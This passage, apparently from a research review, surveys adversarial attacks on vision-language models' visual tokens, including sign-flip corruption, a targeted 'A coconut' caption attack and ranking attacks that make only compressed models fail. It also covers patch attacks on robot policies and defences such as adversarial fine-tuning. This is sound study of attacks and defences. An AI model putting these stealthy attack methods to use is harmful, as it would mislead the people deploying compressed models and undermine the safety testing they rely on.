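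| Sign flip | 19.8% | 0.0% | 68.6% | 0.8% |

Editing 10% of the tokens lowered Qwen's score by 0.6 points with permutation, 8.7 with masking, 8.2 with noise and 63.9 with sign flips. Choosing the tokens by optimization instead of at random lowered the sign-flip score slightly further, to 15.0%.

Changing a token's vector by a larger distance doesn't always do more harm. Masking moves the vector by its own length, and a sign flip moves it by twice that. If two tokens of equal length are more than 60 degrees apart, swapping them changes the vector at each position by more than masking would, yet permutation harmed Qwen the least. The size of the noise is unclear. Taken literally, the printed formula adds a vector about 60 times as long as the token's, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses 3,584 numbers per projected token. But Zhang and colleagues describe the noise as matching the token's scale, so they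 may not have used the formula as printed.

The worst results came on HallusionBench, a set of yes-or-no questions, where flipping 10% of the tokens cut the accuracy of all three Qwen models to about 0.1% or less. Missing information can't explain this, because the other 90% of the tokens were untouched. A model that always answered "yes" would do far better, so these models had presumably stopped giving usable answers. VT-Attack had a similar effect on LLaVA, which could no longer name the capital of France.

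Replacing 10% of the visual tokens with zeros cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on HallusionBench from 65.2% to 29.3%. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) deleted 75% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's visual tokens, and the model lost only about 3% on POPE, which also asks yes-or-no questions. The models and questions differ, but the gap suggests that replacing a token with an unfamiliar vector can do more damage than deleting it.

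InternVL was much less sensitive to partial damage. The 38-billion-parameter version lost only 4.3 points on OCRBench when 10% of its tokens had their signs flipped. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture and the way each family combines images with text, but they didn't test which design feature matters.

### Edits that leave the clusters intact

Permuting visual tokens helps to separate the causes of a model's failure because it changes the tokens' positions but keeps their values. A token that encodes fur may move to where the sky was, but k-means can still find the same clusters, with the same centres and within-cluster scatter. So if a model fails on permuted tokens, neither scattered clusters nor corrupted token values can be the reason.

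Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 93% of its OCRBench score when all its visual tokens were shuffled. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) had found much the same with LLaVA-1.5-7B. Shuffling all its visual tokens lowered accuracy by 0.2 points on POPE, 0.85 on VQAv2 and 2.74 on GQA, another set of questions about photographs. They suggest that LLaVA treats an image largely as an unordered bag of tokens. Its visual token vectors are typically ten to a hundred times larger in magnitude than its word vectors, which they argue weakens the effect of position in self-attention.

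Another possibility is that the tokens still encode their original positions. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* describes a relevant test on pictures of coloured squares.

In that 2026 paper, replacing only the squares' tokens with tokens from an image in the opposite order didn't reliably change the model's answer about the order. When the background strips around the squares were also replaced, the answer switched. The encoder had evidently spread information about order across the background tokens. A shuffled token may therefore still contain some information about its original position, so shuffling may remove less spatial information than it seems to.

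InternVL depends much more on the order of its tokens. When all of them were permuted, InternVL3.5-8B fell to 22.4% on OCRBench, and from 83.2% to 69.7% on MMBench, a broader multiple-choice test. Reading suffers more, as expected, because the same letters in another order make a different word. The families may differ because InternVL cuts large images into tiles and encodes each tile separately. Its tokens can then contain information about their position within a tile, but only their order in the sequence shows where the tile belongs.

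Flipping the sign of every token, as in the extreme case of VEAttack's loss, leaves all distances between tokens unchanged, so the clusters stay intact. The tokens also stay in the same order. Yet all six models scored 0.8% or less on OCRBench. Intact clusters are therefore not enough if the language model can no longer extract what the tokens contain.

That still doesn't show that breaking up clusters is harmless, because masking and Gaussian noise change both the tokens' content and their clusters. Adding noise only in directions that don't affect the language model's output might break up the clusters while keeping each token readable.

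### Tracing a target word through Qwen2.5-VL

Altered tokens don't always lead to a wrong caption. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B caption 200 COCO photographs "A coconut." The attack used a large perturbation budget of 16/255 and ran for 500 steps against the vision encoder alone, then 500 more with the language model included.

The target was followed through the model with the logit lens, which takes an internal vector, applies the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word, and ranks all 152,064 vocabulary entries by the result. A lower rank number for "coconut" means the vector is closer to producing that word. The table shows the average ranks before and after the attack. The ranks before the attack were calculated from the reported changes.

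| Group | Images measured | Projector output, clean → attacked | Last layer, clean → attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Susceptible | 38 | 14,438 → 8,714 | 18,978 → 15,224 |
| Low encoder loss, no target word | 9 | 12,532 → 10,258 | 20,404 → 17,172 |
| Resistant | 50 of 153 | 12,190 → 8,571 | 18,207 → 19,787 |

The attack had moved all three groups towards "coconut" at the projector's output. In the resistant group, the language model then undid the change. The rank of "coconut" became worse than on the clean image around layers 15 to 18 of 28 and stayed worse through the final layer.

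The susceptible group contains the 38 images (19%) for which the first stage reached a low loss and the target word appeared in the caption. Arokiaraj and colleagues say the model usually gave the other images their original, correct description, almost unchanged. But they didn't score the captions for correctness, so the share that stayed correct is unknown. They labeled images "resistant" based only on the first-stage loss, not on the captions.

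Arokiaraj and colleagues explain the result by the language model's prior, the expectations it learned in training. In their account, the encoder's output is corrupted to a similar degree in every image, and the outcome depends on the language model. Its MLPs add stored knowledge in the middle layers, which suppresses the coconut in some images, while in others the model amplifies it. Trucks and trains were susceptible in 50% to 67% of cases, and birds and beds in none. They suggest that the prior has more influence when the subject is familiar and clear-cut than when the scene is cluttered.

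The figures support only part of this. In the susceptible images, the shift towards "coconut" shrank from 5,724 places at the projector to 3,754 at the last layer, so the table shows no amplification between those two points. The shift at the projector was also 58% larger in the susceptible group than in the resistant one, so the encoder's output was not equally affected in the two groups. Arokiaraj and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and comes from one model and one target caption.

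Another of their measurements looks doubtful, because the image probably had no influence on it. They report that after the word "A", "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th as the next word for all 200 images, clean or attacked. They call this an architectural constant, but the likely next word should differ between a photograph of a truck and one of a bird.

Another, simpler explanation for the correct captions is that the tokens still contained the original subject. Moving a bird's tokens towards "coconut" doesn't necessarily remove the bird from them, and Arokiaraj and colleagues tracked only the coconut. VEAttack, which pushes tokens away from their clean directions, ruined most of LLaVA's captions with an eighth of this budget. LLaVA is an older and different model, but the contrast fits the idea that a language model can ignore some added content if it can still read the original.

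### Captions and short answers

Encoder attacks harm captioning more than question answering. With a perturbation limit of 4/255, VEAttack cut average captioning scores by over 90%, but those on VQAv2 and POPE by less than half. To look for a reason, Mei and colleagues measured the language model's attention. The average attention score from output tokens to image tokens was higher for captioning (0.10) than for question answering (0.08), while the score for the user's instruction tokens was lower (0.35 versus 0.47).

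This fits the idea that captioning relies more on the image, but a difference of 0.02 is a weak explanation for such a large gap in damage. Attention scores also don't measure how much the attended tokens affect the answer.

Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026), in *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, tested the dependence directly by removing all image tokens after different layers of the language model, using the same images for every task. Single-token multiple-choice answers held up fairly well when the image tokens were removed early. Captions got much worse, and came close to normal only when the image tokens stayed until the later layers. A caption draws on the image again for each new word, rather than requiring a single decision. This is better evidence for a difference between tasks than the attention scores are, although the experiment removed tokens rather than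 corrupting them.

The scoring exaggerates the difference, however. A CIDEr score can fall almost to zero, while a model that guesses on yes-or-no questions will still get about half of them right. A model whose accuracy falls from 85% to 50% may have lost everything it got from the image, yet the relative drop is only 41%.

Results on TextVQA suggest that how easy the answers are to guess matters more than the question format. TextVQA answers are short, like those in VQAv2, but hard to guess, such as the name on a shop sign. VEAttack lowered the score by 75.7%, much closer to the result for captions than for VQAv2. *PA-Attack* reports a similar contrast for a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B, at 8/255. The model's score fell by 22% on RealWorldQA, which asks questions about everyday scenes, and by 72% on ODinW-13, which requires locating objects.

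### Answers that don't need the image

In one of the failed attacks shown in *PA-Attack*, LLaVA was asked what colour the zebras on the grass were, and it still answered that they were black and white. The question already mentioned the zebras and the grass, and the language model could have supplied the colours from its training, so a correct answer of this kind does not show whether the attack damaged the visual tokens.

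A model can also accept a question's premise when it contradicts what the model gets from the image. In another example, LLaVA captioned an attacked photograph of a plane as a clock on a table and denied that it showed a plane. But when asked what was under the plane, it answered that there was a clock, taking the plane from the question and the clock from the damaged tokens.

Other correct answers survive because the attack missed the relevant content. Two weaker attacks in the same set of examples left "a man is walking" in the caption, and LLaVA correctly answered whether there was a man in the street. Under *PA-Attack*'s own perturbation, the caption described a clock instead of the man, and LLaVA's answers were wrong too. These are selected examples, so they show that correct answers can survive in both ways, but not how often.

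The rest of the scene can also support an answer. Lan and colleagues blacked out the object named in a POPE question, and LLaVA-1.5-7B still answered that it was present in 87% of cases, compared with 97% for the untouched images. The black shape may have revealed what the object was, but LLaVA still answered "yes" 63% of the time when they replaced the object with an unrelated one. Across the models they tested, such changes narrowed the gap between the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", often without changing the answer, so these probabilities can show damage that accuracy does not.

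How much a language model can answer without an image depends on the questions. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models could answer over 15% of the items in existing tests of language priors without the image. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) describes questions designed to prevent this. Six open models answered the basic version correctly 40% to 69% of the time with the image but only 5% to 9% without it, so on questions like these, language priors would do almost nothing to make up for damaged visual tokens.

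A prior can also produce errors when nobody has attacked the image. For example, the prior that produced the right answer for the zebras would fail on a zebra dyed blue. Ma and colleagues collected pictures of rare but real scenes, such as water that appears to flow upwards in a magic show. They asked each of 24 models questions about the pictures without showing it the pictures, then kept the questions it got wrong. With the picture added, GPT-5.5 repeated its wrong answer 26% of the time, the lowest rate of the 24, and the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model did so 72% of the time.

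The language model can't always fall back on its prior when the visual tokens are damaged. When Zhang and colleagues set all the visual tokens to zero, InternVL3.5-4B scored 55.0% on HallusionBench, about what guessing would give. When they flipped the signs of all the tokens, it scored 9.4%. Flipped tokens were worse than blank ones, so they must have interfered with the language model's ability to answer at all. Studies of image attacks could make the same comparison by also asking every question without the image. If the score under attack were close to the no-image score, that would suggest the tokens had become useless, while a lower score would suggest they were interfering with the model's answers.

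### A robot policy with inherited tokens

Damaged visual tokens make errors likely, but the number of errors depends on the task and on how much the language model can infer without the image. A model controlling a robot can infer little. The instruction may name a bowl, but only the camera image shows exactly where the gripper has to go.

Many robot policies start as vision-language models, which developers then train to output movements instead of text. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such policies inherit the original model's weaknesses. Using only the public vision-language model, they computed a visible patch that covered 5% of the camera image. The patch disrupted the projected visual tokens across the whole image and weakened the traces of the objects named in the instruction.

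In simulated tasks, the attack lowered the average success rate of the policy OpenVLA from 68.8% to 33.2%. A patch of random noise lowered it to 49.0%, so more than half of the drop came from having any patch in view. Most of the rest came from disrupting the visual tokens, which alone lowered the success rate to 35.5%. For UniVLA, a second policy built on the same vision-language model, the attack lowered the success rate from 93.1% to 46.0%, and the random patch lowered it to 67.6%.

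Pang and colleagues point out that the attack's advantage over random noise was largest on tasks that depend on spatial relations, at 27 percentage points, and smallest on long tasks, at 8. But the random patch had already reduced success on the long tasks to 21.5%, which left little room for a further fall. Compared with the random patch, the attack lowered success by about 40% on both kinds of task.

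The attack hardly affected a third policy, π0.5, whose success rate was 96.6% without a patch, 94.6% with a random patch and 93.6% with the attack patch. Pang and colleagues offer two reasons: its training altered the original vision-language model more heavily, and it refines each movement over many steps, which may smooth out errors. The first reason would mean that the patch no longer damages the tokens much, while the second would mean that the policy tolerates the damage. The researchers compared clean and attacked tokens only in OpenVLA, so their results don't show which reason applies.

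## Models that merge or discard visual tokens

Many systems reduce the number of visual tokens to save computation. Some merge similar tokens, and others discard the tokens with the lowest importance scores. A small change to the image can change which tokens a system merges or discards. An attacker can exploit this to make a model answer incorrectly about an image only when it compresses the tokens.

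### The cost of visual tokens

Self-attention computes a weight for every pair of tokens, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 576 visual tokens and a 64-token prompt, LLaVA-1.5 has 640² = 409,600 pairs in each attention head. Keeping only 115 of the visual tokens leaves 179² = 32,041 pairs, about 13 times fewer. This reduction matters more for long inputs. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives Qwen2.5-VL's limit as 16,000 visual tokens for several images or a video. Many of those tokens are redundant, because neighbouring patches of a lawn or a wall contain much the same information.

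### Merging tokens in ClustViT

ClustViT is a vision transformer for semantic segmentation that merges tokens partway through the network. Montello, Güldenring and Nalpantidis (2025), in *ClustViT*, put a small extra network after one of the early layers. It assigns each token to one of at most $k$ clusters or leaves the token alone. ClustViT then replaces the $n_c$ tokens of cluster $c$ with their mean,

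$$E_c = \frac{1}{n_c} \sum_{i \in c} t_i,$$

and the remaining layers process only these means and the unassigned tokens. Segmentation needs an output for every patch, so a final module combines each original token with the updated mean of its cluster and puts the result back in place.

The model learns to form clusters during training rather than using k-means. Montello and colleagues used the ground-truth outlines in the training images to find patches that lie entirely within one class, then took the $k$ most common classes in each image as the target clusters. Two dogs in one photograph would therefore share a cluster.

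The table compares ClustViT, which forms up to three clusters after the third layer, with the same network without merging. Accuracy is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, ClustViT | Images per second, plain | Images per second, ClustViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADE20K, varied scenes | 49.2% | 46.1% | 36.1 | 47.6 |
| SUIM, underwater | 69.9% | 62.0% | 70.8 | 106.7 |
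| RumexWeeds, grassland | 51.3% | 49.8% | 74.1 | 114.5 |

Merging works best on the grassland images, where most patches show the same background. It reduces accuracy most on SUIM, where the share of correctly labelled area fell by about nine points for objects covering 5% to 30% of the image, but by only 1.3 points for larger ones. Montello and colleagues did not test ClustViT under attack, so it is not known whether its clusters survive a perturbation.

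### When one token changes cluster

A small example shows what could go wrong. Suppose each token in a photograph of a ball on grass has a value from 0 (pure grass) to 10 (pure ball). Nine grass tokens are at 0, two ball tokens are at 10, and a token on the ball's edge is at 5.2. If the boundary between the clusters is at 5, the edge token joins the ball cluster, and the merged ball token has the value (10 + 10 + 5.2)/3 = 8.4.

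An attacker now lowers the edge token from 5.2 to 4.8. The token then joins the grass cluster, so the merged ball token becomes 10 and the merged grass token rises from 0 to 0.48. Changing the edge token by 0.4 has moved the ball's average by 1.6. If the token had stayed in the ball cluster, the average would have moved by only 0.4/3, or about 0.13.

When a token $x$ leaves a cluster of $n$ tokens with mean $\mu$, the mean moves by $(\mu - x)/(n-1)$. Moving one token barely changes a cluster of a hundred, so the risk is to small objects. Suppose the ball covers only one patch, with the value 5.2. If an attacker lowers it to 4.8 and it joins 99 grass tokens, the merged token has the value 0.048 and no ball token is left.

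A crossing is not always harmful. In the first case, the merged ball token became a purer example of a ball, and the attacks on LLaVA-Med's tokenizer showed that every token's code can change without harming the answers. ClustViT also keeps the original tokens for its final step, so it could recover some of the ball's content, whereas a language model that receives only merged tokens does not have the originals to draw on.

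Some merging methods also use importance scores. *TCFormer* (Zeng, Jin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier vision transformer, groups tokens by the distance between their features. It then averages the tokens in each group, weighting each token $x_j$ by $e^{p_j}$, where $p_j$ is a learned score. An attacker could change the merged result without moving any token to a different cluster, by raising the score of an uninformative token.

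### When one token drops out of the ranking

Pruning methods rank the tokens and keep the top of the list. In vision-language models the score is often the attention that a token receives from the user's question,

$$s_j = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{i \in R} A_{ij},$$

where $R$ is a set of text tokens and $A_{ij}$ is the attention weight from text token $i$ to visual token $j$. FastV, a widely used method, puts only the last text token in $R$. It ranks the visual tokens once, in an early layer of the language model, and drops the low-scoring ones for good.

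Suppose the question is whether the picture contains a ball, and the model keeps three tokens out of six.

| Patch | Score, clean | Score, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dog's head | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Dog's body | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| Ball | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Grass | 0.129 | 0.131 |
| Fence | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| Sky | 0.100 | 0.100 |

If the model keeps all six tokens, the ball's weight falls by 1.5%, which would hardly affect the answer. If it keeps only three, the grass token replaces the ball token, and later layers receive no ball token. The attacker can do this without altering the ball, because attention weights sum to one, so raising the grass's score lowers the other tokens' weights, and only the order of the weights determines which tokens are kept.

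### Failures under FastV and SparseVLM

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether compression makes models more sensitive to random noise. They ran LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL on POPE and used FastV to keep between 10% and 100% of the visual tokens. Noise reduced accuracy more when the models kept fewer tokens. With noise of up to 32/255, LLaVA's accuracy fell by 2.3 points with all its tokens and by 9.3 points with 20% of them.

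The effect is less consistent in their other results, which cover noise at a 20% retention rate for three models (LLaVA, its successor LLaVA-NeXT, and Qwen2.5-VL) on three tests. Compression with FastV increased the points lost in six of nine comparisons. Compression with SparseVLM, which ranks tokens in several layers and merges some of the low-ranked ones, did so in two of nine.

A good experiment supports their explanation for the POPE result. They gave the model the noisy image but made the compressor use the token ranking from the clean image. Accuracy returned almost to its clean level, so the noise had left the tokens mostly readable, and the harm came from keeping the wrong ones. No one has yet run a control of this kind for an attack on token clusters.

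They then designed an attack to exploit the ranking. It has full access to the model, the question and the compression rule, and it changes only patches with low importance scores. For a low-ranked token $l$ and a high-ranked token $m$, one term of its loss is

$$-\log \sigma(s_l - s_m),$$

which shrinks as $s_l$ rises above $s_m$. Another term pushes the promoted tokens away from their clean content, so that they carry little useful information once the compressor keeps them. The budget is 32/255, several times larger than in most encoder-only attacks. The table gives accuracy on POPE with FastV.

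| Tokens kept | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, attacked | Qwen2.5-VL, clean | Qwen2.5-VL, attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 97.8% | 90.0–96.5% | 95.5% | 81.7–91.1% |
| 50% | 95.2% | 60.5% | 93.3% | 37.9% |
| 40% | 94.0% | 56.2% | 91.7% | 29.4% |
| 30% | 91.6% | 47.6% | 90.0% | 22.2% |
| 20% | 88.4% | 36.3% | 82.0% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 74.0% | 15.9% | 78.5% | 10.8% |

The first row gives ranges because Zhang and colleagues computed a new perturbation for each retention rate. Accuracy under attack fell each time more tokens were removed, except that Qwen2.5-VL scored slightly higher with 10% of tokens kept than with 20%. The lowest scores are far below chance, so the models were probably answering that things in the picture were absent or had stopped giving usable answers.

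The uncompressed models withstand this attack largely because it avoids the important patches. They are still vulnerable to an ordinary attack without that restriction, which cut LLaVA's accuracy to 12.1% with all tokens and 12.7% with a fifth of them. The practical danger is that a developer tests the full model, finds no problem with an image, and then deploys a compressed version that fails on it.

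Zhang and colleagues also tracked how the tokens rank across layers. The attack brings unimportant tokens into the top hundred at the second layer. In the full model, later layers shift their attention back to the informative tokens, but a compressed model has already deleted them.

Averaged over the three models and three tests at a 20% retention rate, the attack cut accuracy by 61% with FastV and by 52% with SparseVLM. SparseVLM's merging may have preserved some information that FastV discards. But SparseVLM also uses more text tokens for its scores and compresses in several layers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

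A second version of the attack needs no access to the target model. It surrounds the image with a patterned frame that covers about 30% of the patches, and it can change the frame's pixels by any amount. The frame's tokens then displace those of the picture. This attack transferred between LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL, though anyone looking at the image would notice the frame.

The obvious defence is to remove the regions that the model ranks highest, since the attack has promoted them. In one test, this raised LLaVA's accuracy with compression under attack from 33.7% to 66.9%, but lowered accuracy on clean images from 84.1% to 65.5%, because the highest-ranked regions of a clean image are usually the ones that matter.

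### Compression-specific failures with access to the encoder only

Two studies from September 2026 consider a harder setting for the attacker, who can use only the vision encoder and doesn't know what question the model will be asked or how its visual tokens will be compressed.

*Still There, No Longer Seen* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a compression-specific failure as a case where the model answers a question about an attacked image correctly with all its tokens but incorrectly after compression. It counts only questions that the model answered correctly before the attack, both with and without compression, which excludes errors that compression causes on clean images.

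Their attack, CIRA, is designed to reverse the encoder's importance ranking. It also penalizes changes in the direction of the important tokens it demotes, so that the full model can still use them. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 1,000 questions each from POPE, TextVQA and MME, which is a broader test of perception and reasoning. The compressors kept 192, 128, 64 or 32 of the 576 tokens. VisPruner and FastV select tokens. VisionZip keeps the most important tokens and merges the rest into a few others by similarity, and PruMerge also combines selection with merging.

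On average, 20.35% of the eligible questions became compression-specific failures, while the attack made 6.92% of the answers wrong when the models kept all tokens. The failure rate rose as the models kept fewer tokens. With VisionZip on TextVQA, it was 11.4% at 192 tokens and 31.7% at 32. VEAttack produced few such failures because it usually made the answer wrong even when the model kept all tokens.

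Li and colleagues also ran the attack from *Less Is More*. With VisionZip on POPE, it caused compression-specific failures in only 3.2% of cases, compared with 17.8% for CIRA. A likely reason is that the older attack manipulates attention from the question inside the language model, which need not affect how VisionZip ranks tokens by the class token's attention in the encoder.

The study's strongest evidence that the choice of tokens can decide the answer comes from changing that choice directly. Li and colleagues took images on which LLaVA with VisionZip had just begun to fail under VEAttack. Without changing the attacked tokens or their number, they replaced 7.5% of the tokens that VisionZip had kept individually with others that it had not. Swaps chosen with knowledge of the right answer, which no real compressor would have, corrected 42.0% of the answers. Random swaps corrected 17.4%,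 probably because the images were selected to be borderline.

The tokens' content also mattered. Restoring left-out tokens helped by 20.5 percentage points when the attack had changed their direction least, but by only 10.3 points when the attack had changed their direction most. A compressor that picks the right patches gains less if the attack has already damaged their tokens.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a similar idea in *Feature-Aware Token Attack for Compression-Triggered Stealthy Failures in Large Vision-Language Models*, with a perturbation budget of only 2/255. Their attack lowers the class token's attention to the 64 patches it attends to most, while keeping those patches' tokens pointing in the same directions as in the clean image. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions that it answered correctly with the picture and incorrectly with a black image, which excludes most questions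 that the language model could answer from its training alone.

Across four tests and four compressors, the attack lowered average accuracy by 3.5 points with all 576 tokens, 5.5 points with 192 and 15.6 points with 16. The results for individual compressors differ from this average pattern. The table shows the points each lost to the attack with 192 tokens and, for comparison, with no compression.

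| Compressor | TextVQA | VQAv2, open answers | ScienceQA | VQAv2, multiple choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.4 | 2.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| VisionZip | 5.8 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| VisPruner | 7.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| FlowCut | 5.2 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 |
| PruMerge | 24.1 | 5.0 | 14.5 | 4.1 |

At this size, nearly all the extra damage comes from PruMerge, which merges nearby features. Merging alone can't explain it, because VisionZip, which also merges tokens, loses about as much as the uncompressed model, as do VisPruner and FlowCut. All three become more vulnerable with fewer tokens, and at 64 tokens each loses between 8 and 10.3 points on TextVQA.

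The result therefore only weakly suggests that some ways of merging are fragile. PruMerge also chooses tokens using the class token's attention, which is what the attack changes, so its selection step could be the cause instead. Yan and colleagues also refilled all 576 positions after compression, giving each the features of the most similar remaining token. LLaVA therefore always received a full-length sequence, and even a compressor that only selects tokens behaved a little like a clustering method, with the kept tokens as centres. A system that deletes tokens without refilling their positions might fail more or less often.

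### Pruning as a defence

Removing tokens could also help, if the tokens it removes are the ones that mislead the model. Gu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Token Compression Enhances Robustness of MLLMs*, remove what they call out-of-distribution tokens, meaning visual tokens that fit poorly with the text. Their distance for visual token $j$ is

$$D_j = \min_{i \in S} (-A_{ij}) = -\max_{i \in S} A_{ij},$$

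where $S$ is the last half of the text tokens and $A_{ij}$ is averaged over attention heads. The method discards the tokens with the largest distance, which are those that no token in $S$ attends to strongly. Despite its name, this is another importance ranking. It doesn't measure how far a token lies from a cluster centre, and these tokens are not the high-norm outliers of clean images.

The method does fairly well on clean images. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on POPE rose from 84.4% to 85.0% with it, while FastV lowered it to 78.6%. But the model got worse at reading text. Its score on OCRBench fell from 861 to 753 out of 1,000 at the method's strongest setting, which removes 75% of the tokens.

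There is much less evidence on how well models answer questions about attacked images. Gu and colleagues paired questions from GQA with images attacked using CAGE, which targets tokens likely to survive compression.

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL | Clean | Attacked | Points lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All tokens | 60.27% | 39.16% | 21.11 |
| FastV | 56.46% | 35.72% | 20.74 |
| Pruning by Gu and colleagues | 60.53% | 39.70% | 20.83 |

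Their pruning raised accuracy under attack by 0.54 points, but about half of that gain also appeared on clean images. The attack lowered the accuracy of all three versions by nearly the same number of points. Even with 10,000 questions, each accuracy would have a standard error of about half a point, and the paper gives no error bars for this comparison. The result is good evidence that careful pruning need not make answers less robust, but weak evidence that it makes them more robust.

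Gu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the pruning rule and can compute gradients through it. The attacker optimized the pixels for up to 1,500 steps, with budgets from 16/255 to unlimited, and succeeded if the model complied with a harmful request. Knowing the rule made the attack more successful at every budget, though still less successful than against the unpruned model. They didn't measure how many ordinary questions the model would still answer correctly against such an attacker, which is the most important test for a defence, so it is unknown whether the gain on GQA would hold.

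### How pruning can both help and harm

The findings conflict less than the titles suggest, partly because the papers use different measures. A compression-specific failure is an answer that goes from right to wrong when the model drops tokens. Accuracy also reflects answers that go from wrong to right. Suppose a model under attack answers 650 of 1,000 questions correctly. If pruning then makes 50 of those answers wrong and 60 of the others right, there are 50 compression-specific failures, but accuracy rises by one percentage point.

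Pruning tokens can undo some of an attack's damage. When Zhang and colleagues used an ordinary attack that does not account for compression, accuracy was higher with FastV than with all tokens in four of nine comparisons. For Qwen2.5-VL on MME, it was 32.7% with FastV and 20.5% with all tokens. The more an attack lowers the full model's accuracy, the more room pruning has to raise it, so an attack that barely affects the full model leaves almost none.

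The pruning rules also differ. FastV judges each visual token by how strongly the last text token attends to it in the second layer. Gu and colleagues also consider other text tokens. If the question is whether the ball is left of the dog, they would keep the ball's patch when the word "ball" attends strongly to it, which might happen even when the last token doesn't. They also use separate validation data to choose the layer at which to prune. On HallusionBench, pruning worked best in the middle layers, after information from the image had reached the text tokens. The chosen setting removed only a quarter of the visual tokens, while the main tests of *Less Is More* removed four fifths.

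The attacks were not equally well targeted at the two pruning rules. Gu and colleagues tested the same CAGE images against FastV and their own pruning rule, but those images were not computed to attack their rule. Zhang and colleagues designed their ranking attack to target the compressors it broke. A fair comparison would target the middle-layer rule with a ranking attack and measure accuracy on ordinary questions.

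### Importance rankings and token clusters

Most of this evidence concerns importance rankings. The clean-ranking control in *Less Is More*, the token swaps by Li and colleagues and the pruning by Gu and colleagues all change which tokens survive, but none of them tests whether tokens from the same object stay close together. The ranking can change completely without the clusters moving. CIRA and the attack by Yan and colleagues are even designed to preserve the directions of the important tokens, so the clusters those tokens form may well remain intact when the compressed model fails.

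Only the results with compressors that merge tokens are relevant to clusters, and PruMerge, VisionZip and SparseVLM all combine merging with a ranking. ClustViT would allow a cleaner test. A researcher could attack an image, run ClustViT on it once with the cluster assignments computed from the attacked image and once with those from the clean image, and compare the segmentations. If the clean assignments restored most of the accuracy, the damage would be in the grouping. Otherwise, the attack must have damaged the content of the tokens.

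## Vision encoders trained to resist perturbations

A developer can also defend a vision-language model by changing its vision encoder so that perturbations move the tokens less. The usual method is adversarial fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained encoder on images perturbed to fool it. With such an encoder, LLaVA keeps much more of its captioning ability under attack. It is harder to establish whether token clusters play a role in this robustness, because most research on clusters and robustness concerns clusters of whole images rather than of tokens.

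### TeCoA: training with class labels

Adversarial training alternates between searching for a perturbation that raises the network's loss on an image and adjusting the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image. Applying the standard form of this training to CLIP damages the match between images and text that makes CLIP useful. According to *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of such defences, Mao and colleagues were the first to identify this problem. Their method, TeCoA (2023), keeps the text in the loss.

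Let $\phi(x)$ be CLIP's vector for image $x$, and let $f_k(x)$ be the cosine between $\phi(x)$ and CLIP's vector for the text "A photo of" followed by the name of class $k$. If $y$ is the correct class, the loss on one image is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; -\log \frac{e^{f_y(z)}}{\sum_{k} e^{f_k(z)}}.$$

The maximum runs over all images $z$ within the perturbation budget, and projected gradient descent approximates it. Training therefore pulls the worst-case perturbed version of a dog photograph towards the text for "dog" and away from the texts for other classes.

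Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, point out two weaknesses of this loss. It uses only ImageNet's class names, so the encoder can become much worse at matching images with any other text. The cosine similarity also ignores a vector's length, so training could triple the length of $\phi(x)$ for one image and halve it for another without changing the loss. A language model that receives the unnormalized vectors would then get input unlike anything in its training.

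### FARE: staying close to the original encoder

Schlarmann and colleagues proposed FARE, which uses neither labels nor text. It compares the new encoder's output on the perturbed image with the original encoder's output on the clean one:

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \lVert \phi(z) - \phi_{\text{Org}}(x) \rVert_2^2.$$

The original encoder $\phi_{\text{Org}}$ stays fixed. The clean image is one of the candidates for $z$, so a low loss also means that the new encoder's outputs for clean images are similar to the original's. Schlarmann and colleagues trained the new encoder for two epochs on ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training, and then put it into LLaVA without retraining the projector or the language model.

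Both losses act on the class token, because CLIP computes $\phi(x)$ from it. Schlarmann and colleagues argue that when the FARE loss approaches zero, a vision-language model can use the new encoder without any effect on its performance. This doesn't strictly follow for LLaVA, because its language model receives the patch tokens, and many different sets of patch tokens could produce the same class token. For example, if the class token gives two patches equal weight and their values change by $d$ and $-d$, the changes cancel in the average, so the FARE loss hardly penalises them.

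FARE nevertheless works fairly well in LLaVA, probably because the fine-tuning is short and starts from CLIP's own weights. Large changes in the patch tokens also usually affect the class token, so training limits many of them indirectly. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B under a white-box attack. Each encoder's name is followed by the perturbation budget used in its training.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 4/255 |
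| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 |

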